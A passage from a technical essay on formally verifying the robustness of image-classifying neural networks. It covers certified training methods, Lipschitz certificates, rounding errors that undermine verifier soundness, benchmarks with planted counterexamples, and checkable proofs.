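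Other benchmarks confirm that parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. One set of fully connected networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools decided all of its instances. The ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Some of their properties originally took days to decide, but three tools now decide all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. The winning tool could not decide 40 instances on the CIFAR-100 networks, which have at most 3.8 million parameters.

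The number of unstable ReLUs and the looseness of the first bound would describe an instance more usefully than the parameter count, which doesn't depend on the property being checked. An engineer can find both with a single bounding pass.

### Training a network to suit the verifier

An engineer who hasn't yet trained the network can train it so that even coarse bounds are enough to verify it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each training image. Adversarial training reduces the loss under the worst change an attack finds within the allowed box, but the attack may miss a worse one. Certified training calculates guaranteed bounds on the scores over the whole box and reduces the largest loss these bounds permit. The true worst loss can't exceed this limit, so a low enough limit proves that no allowed change to that training image makes the network misclassify it.

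The bounds nearly always come from interval bound propagation (IBP). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that, perhaps surprisingly, this works better than training with tighter bounds. Training usually starts with ordinary images, then increases ε slowly from 0, because the early bounds are otherwise too loose to learn from.

#### What intervals rule out

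The three-pixel classifier shows why this reduces accuracy. Suppose its filter is (a, −a), where a is learned in training, and its "no edge" score stays at 0.4. Let the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) be labeled "edge" and the strip (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) "no edge". Their edge scores are 0.5a and 0.1a, so any a between 0.8 and 4 classifies both strips correctly.

Now let each pixel change by up to 0.08:

- The edge score of the first strip can fall to 0.34a. It must stay above 0.4, so a has to be greater than 1.18.
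- The edge score of the second strip can rise to 0.26a. It must stay below 0.4, so a has to be less than 1.54.
- Intervals ignore the shared middle pixel and give an upper bound of 0.42a for the second strip. For a proof with this bound, a has to be less than 0.95.

With a = 1.3, the network is robust on both strips, and a verifier that splits cases can prove it. Interval training rules out this network because no value of a satisfies both the first and third conditions, so training must sacrifice either one of the two proofs or some accuracy.

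#### Mixing in an attack

Newer methods use intervals less strictly. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a backward linear pass for the output. SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the image it finds. MTL-IBP runs an attack as well and minimises the mixture

α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack).

A smaller α gives the network more freedom, while a larger one makes proofs easier. Neither SABR's loss nor this mixture is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

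These methods depend on strong verifiers, though. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, one published MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 51.4% with fast bounds alone and 63.2% with branch and bound. At 8/255, branch and bound raises the certified accuracy of a similar network only from 34.6% to 35.4%.

### Certified accuracy and its price

The six networks in the competition's hardest CNN benchmark, all trained with MTL-IBP, are among the best available. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness level.

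| Images and allowed change | Width | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

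He and colleagues reached 93.6% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2015 with a 110-layer residual network. The best certified network is about 10 points less accurate at 2/255 and 36 points less accurate at 8/255. Some of that gap comes from using a much smaller network, so it overstates how much accuracy is lost to certified training. Still, a classifier that gets 43% of small photographs wrong isn't much use, even if its answers are stable.

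Even a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by only about 3% of its range, which a person would hardly notice in most photographs.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is robust. *LiST* (2026) pairs it with accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound because attacks can miss counterexamples. The undecided images also limit the true value, which lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may well be more robust, but its proofs are harder to find. At 8/255, the extra width does not change the number of undecided images, probably because stronger training leaves so little for the verifier to do.

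#### How much of the progress is real

Most papers on certified training report one or two hand-tuned networks per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead ran 300 automated training trials for each method and benchmark, and compared the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. Older methods did much better than in their original papers. CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at perturbation radius 2/255 rose from 57.1% to 60.9%, while its ordinary accuracy rose from 67.6% to 76.3%.

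At a perturbation size of 8/255, progress has nearly stopped. In one comparison, plain IBP reaches a certified accuracy of 35.4%, MTL-IBP 35.3%, SABR 35.0% and CROWN-IBP 34.4%. The newer methods are clearly better at smaller perturbations. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP reaches 30.7% certified and 39.8% ordinary accuracy, compared with 21.6% and 32.1% for IBP. SABR tends to keep more ordinary accuracy than MTL-IBP but certifies slightly fewer inputs.

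All of these figures are probably too high, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose the training settings by their results on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it to keep their results comparable. When they instead held back a fifth of the training images and chose the settings on those, the results got worse in almost every case, though having less data to train on may explain part of the drop.

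Proofs also take a lot of computing. Verifying the selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and left the comparison between networks unchanged. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that researchers should aim for networks that take little computing to verify, rather than for the last few proofs that a longer time limit can add. That seems to me the right priority for anyone who has to verify a network again after every retraining.

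### Lipschitz bounds

A different kind of network comes with its own guarantee and needs no verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a classifier with a known L, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a simple certificate. The prediction can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the change to the input stays below

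(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

A single run of the network gives both scores. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 2.2, the certified radius is 0.57. The radius can be computed quickly enough to check every camera frame while the system is in use, but branch and bound is too slow for this.

Finding a small L is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one that is far too large. In the three-pixel network, the convolution has a constant of √3, the ReLUs have 1 and the final sum has √2, so the product is √6 ≈ 2.45. The true constant is √2 ≈ 1.41. For the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the nearest tie is 0.071 away. The certified radius is 0.050 with the true constant but only 0.029 with the product.

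In a deep network, these overestimates multiply. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports bounds for 18-layer residual networks on ImageNet. The smallest bound is about 52,500, for a network with 66% accuracy. Even if the top two scores differed by 10, the certified radius would be about 0.00013. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing a single value by one brightness level changes the input by 0.0039, about 30 times that radius.

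Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore restrict every layer to a constant of 1, so their product is also 1. Training then has to separate the scores as widely as possible. *LiST* points out that the restriction often limits what the network can express, which keeps the network from producing the large gaps between scores that the certificate needs.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the best methods for changes of limited Euclidean length. Their certified radii aren't comparable with the per-pixel limits in the table above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of 0.43, and changing each by 8/255 gives 1.74. A Euclidean guarantee would need a radius at least that large to cover every change the per-pixel limit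 allows.

### Full-size ImageNet

The interval-trained networks above stop at Tiny ImageNet, whose images have about a twelfth as many pixels as the usual ImageNet input. For full-size images, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 74% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, but the guarantee is statistical and applies to a smoothed classifier.

The VGG16 proofs can't fill this gap, because 18 selected properties don't establish a certified accuracy. Measuring certified accuracy would mean checking thousands of images while allowing every pixel to change. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes per VGG16 property. At that rate, checking the 50,000 images that researchers normally use to test ImageNet classifiers could take one machine almost two years, and many of the results might still be "unknown".

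## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds nearly every result it computes, so its scores differ slightly from those of the function. The verifier also makes rounding errors and may have bugs. A wrong "proved" does more harm than an "unknown" because people stop looking for a counterexample once a property is reported as proved.

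### The order of addition

Double precision, the 64-bit number format, keeps 53 binary digits of each number. Above 2⁵³ it therefore skips the odd numbers. Suppose a program adds from left to right and rounds down, towards minus infinity:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

In the first sum, 2⁵³ + 1 falls between two representable numbers, and rounding down removes the 1. The second sum needs no rounding. In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 1.

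CNNs compute many long sums. A 3×3 filter on 64 channels adds 576 products for every output. A graphics processor splits this work among parallel units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. On some systems the order changes from one run to the next.

Careful verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that this is the wrong guarantee, because the interval may miss the value that the deployed program computes. For example, a verifier that adds in the second order above gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum, but a computer that adds in the first order gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had also used the first order,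 its interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both results.

The paper proves that interval arithmetic has this weakness on any system that may add numbers in any order. CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes have the same weakness. Sorting the numbers first doesn't help, since adding them from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible result. The paper conjectures that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

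### Networks that change after verification

To test real verifiers, *No Soundness in the Real World* altered a CNN that has two convolutional layers and classifies handwritten digits, making versions whose behaviour depends on the number format or the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled images one at a time, and 98.11% when the same processor handled them in batches of ten.

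The paper ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations: β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, MN-BaB, MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono. Each of the ten configurations analysed four altered networks on 100 digits. All ten caught the network that reacted to batch size, six missed one that was harder to detect, and all ten missed the other two. One of those two never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it is a failure only if soundness has to cover every order of operations that hardware might use. The other reacts to the number format, and its misbehaviour is easy to reproduce.

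These networks were designed to mislead, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence. Murray examined a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof that its code is correct. That proof assumes that the network also uses exact arithmetic.

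Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among images with normal 8-bit pixel values found none. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search refuted 24 certificates for handwritten digits (0.25% of those issued), 204 for pictures of clothing (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples.

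Rounding seems a minor concern for a network trained in-house, but if the weights come from an untrusted supplier, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can't rule out tampering.

### Verification that includes rounding

If the deployed program always adds numbers in the same known order, interval propagation can follow that order using the program's precision and rounding rules. *No Soundness in the Real World* notes that the bounds are then sound for the deployed program. But a proof based on these bounds applies only to that exact setup, and an update to the software library could invalidate it.

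Another option is an error bound that holds for every order. When a program adds n products, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × the sum of the products' absolute values,

apart from a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 576 products, the error is at most 0.0034% of the sum of absolute values. Some libraries compute convolutions by a different algorithm to save multiplications, and those would need a different bound.

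Murray uses this bound to extend Lipschitz certificates to rounded arithmetic. A rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make the output jump even when two inputs are almost identical. The argument therefore goes through the exact network. Take an input x and any x′ within a distance ε:

1. At x, the gap between the top score and a rival score differs from its exact value by at most E₁.
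2. Between x and x′, the exact gap shrinks by at most L·ε, where L is its Lipschitz constant.
3. At x′, the computed gap differs from the exact one by at most E₂.

The prediction can't change if, for every rival class,

computed gap at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

For the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), the three-pixel network's scores differ by 0.1, and this gap changes at most √2 times as fast as the input. A perturbation of size ε = 0.05 can therefore shrink the gap by at most about 0.071, which leaves 0.029. Rounding errors in a network this small are below a millionth in 32-bit arithmetic, so the certificate holds. In a deep network, each layer adds new rounding errors and may amplify earlier ones.

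Murray tested the method on six fully connected networks. The image networks have eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons, and the particle physics network has five layers of 1,024. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. The last column uses an additional run in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual size of the errors and intermediate values.

| Data | ε | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, measured |
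|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27 percentage points in the worst-case column, but the 62-class network, which has the same architecture, loses barely one. Murray attributes the difference to the task. CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with ε, so the rounding errors are large compared with the change the certificate allows.

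After a one-time calculation that takes seconds to minutes per network, the certifier takes a few milliseconds per input. It rejected every certificate that Murray's earlier searches had refuted. It certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, which many deployed networks use. ERAN's GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks even with 32-bit numbers.

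None of these networks is convolutional. The theory would cover a convolution written as a matrix, but it would have to be extended to handle max pooling and residual connections, and the matrix for a large image would be enormous.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the sums fit the format. Binarised networks benefit from this, as do quantised networks that run entirely on integers.

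### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

Rounding also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but satisfied it on another, a problem Kaulen and colleagues hadn't noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the results under two rules, one strict and one with a tolerance of 0.000001.

The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from the sampling tool SobolBox, but the other tools' total also rose, from 7 to 58. CORA's count rose from 2 to 20, NNV's from 0 to 19, NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17 and PyRAT's from 0 to 2. For each of these four tools, the number of accepted "unsatisfiable" answers fell by as much as its errors rose, so the tolerance turned 51 accepted proofs into errors.

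Those 51 proofs may all have been correct. The three-pixel network satisfies y ≤ 1, and a counterexample would need y > 1. With the tolerance, y > 0.999999 is enough, so the strip (1, 0, 0) counts as a counterexample and a verifier with a valid proof loses points.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If the output in the organisers' reference run falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool avoids a penalty, but the organisers don't use its counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also rounded, so a borderline case might come out differently on another machine. The rule makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't establish which machine's result is correct.

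### Hidden counterexamples

Competitions detect a false "proved" only when another tool finds a counterexample, so errors on hard instances can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by planting counterexamples that attacks have trouble finding.

They choose a point near the edge of the allowed box and train a network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to keep the network correct elsewhere in the box. They then attack the network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second collection of attacks. They discard the instance if any attack finds a counterexample. In two networks they examined closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network classifies correctly, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

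The benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. The image networks take inputs of only 5×5 pixels. The benchmark also includes ordinary instances, so a developer can't assume that every property is false. A verifier passes if it never reports "proved" on an instance with a planted counterexample.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on CNNs with average pooling. On one of these networks, each tool "proved" all nine false properties when it split on ReLUs. The cause was auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that both use, which assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width. In the test networks it didn't, and the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

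These two tools would have agreed if checked against each other. Because they share a library, that agreement would have been only weak evidence that their answers were correct.

The 2023 version of Marabou also "proved" false properties: 90% and 100% of them on two transformers, and all of them on a CNN with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an outside optimisation program, but haven't found the exact cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither supports the transformers. No verifier gave a false proof on the CNNs that used ReLU and ordinary convolutions without pooling.

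#### Formulas with known answers

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns Boolean formulas into networks, much as in the NP-hardness argument. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables each, and the proposer knows in advance that fifty have a solution and fifty don't. The benchmark can therefore test for errors in both directions, whereas SoundnessBench mainly tests for false proofs. But the networks are fully connected with one hidden layer, so they can't expose a bug in pooling or convolution. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions hadn't yet scored verifiers against the known answers, although they plan to explore this.

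In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate (an early prototype), 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV had none. The counts include both false proofs and violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, but only the false proofs would lead an engineer to trust an unsafe network.

### Proofs that another program can check

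A verifier could also output a proof with its answer. A much simpler program, the checker, would then confirm the proof, so a bug in the verifier's search would no longer matter.

Branch and bound suits this well. Its proof is a list of cases, plus a short calculation for each. The calculation relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem stating that if linear inequalities have no common solution, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. For the three-pixel network and y ≤ 1.2, the proof could be:

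| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 ≤ 0 | r2 ≤ (h2 + 1)/2, half of x2 ≤ 1, half of −x3 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 1 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0 | x1 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 1 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | x1 ≤ 1, −x3 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 1 |

Each result contradicts y > 1.2. The checker confirms that the cases cover every strip, then does the additions in exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. The checker must also confirm that h2 lies between −1 and 1, because the upper line in the first case depends on that range. In a deep network, justifying all such ranges can be a large part of the proof.

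This proof has three cases and seven multipliers, but a proof for a hard instance can have millions of cases. A proof with a million cases that stores a 4-byte slope for each of 10,000 unstable ReLUs in every case takes up 40 GB. At a millisecond per case, checking it would take about 17 minutes. Checking it with exact fractions could be far slower, since they need more digits as a calculation goes on.

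Kaulen and colleagues cite work on proof generation by Isac and colleagues (2022), Duong and colleagues (2025) and Elboher and colleagues (2025). They describe mandatory proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers as a longer-term goal, and the 2026 competition still didn't require them. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing tools work only with a particular verifier, so they can't be used to test others. A checked proof based on exact arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

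#### Certifiers with a proof of their own

Tobler and colleagues' certifier relies on one proof about the program instead of a new proof for every answer. This is feasible because a Lipschitz certifier is short, whereas branch and bound on a graphics processor requires far more code.

Exact fractions make this certifier slow to set up. According to Murray, bounding the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours. Murray's version does the most computationally intensive step in 64-bit arithmetic, adds a proven limit on the rounding error, and finishes the whole network in 19.5 seconds. The resulting bounds agree with the exact ones to about ten digits.

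Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, which checks mathematical proofs line by line, but did not verify the certifier itself, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. The certifier's exact-arithmetic core reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' program on three networks, which is good evidence that it is correct but not a proof. The guarantee also depends on the deployed software following the standard rounding rules. Murray ran the networks with separate code because TensorFlow replaces the smallest 32-bit numbers with zero, which the machine-checked theory doesn't cover.

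### The files on either side of the proof

Even a perfect verifier analyses only the file it receives. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to another format. If the export introduces an error, the proof applies to the exported network and may not hold for the one they trained.

In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2025) define networks in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in two ways, as a directed graph of neurons and as a sequence of layers, and prove that the two definitions agree for networks that both can represent. To load a trained network, an importer reads one file that describes the layers and another that contains the weights as raw 32-bit numbers. Only the order and shape of the entries in the first file determine where each weight belongs. The importer is ordinary program code, so the equivalence proof doesn't rule out mistakes in it.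 By default, the importer also turns the weights into exact real numbers, so proofs about the imported network don't account for rounding when the trained network runs.

Suppose an export reverses the filter of the three-pixel network from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The new network adds up rises in brightness instead of falls, but y ≤ 1.2 is still true, so the proof succeeds and does not reveal the error. Running the original and exported networks on a few hundred inputs would expose it. This comparison should start from the original photographs, because the code that resizes and rescales them is usually outside the verified file. It should end with the program that will be deployed, since a compiler may have rewritten the graph.

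The property file needs the same care. If someone types 0.67 instead of 0.84 as the upper limit for a pixel whose lower limit is 0.76, no input meets both conditions, so the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable" for any network. Checking that the original image lies inside the box catches this mistake, but not a mistake of scale. If the network expects pixel values from 0 to 255 but the author chose ε = 0.04 for values from 0 to 1, the box contains the original image and no other 8-bit image.
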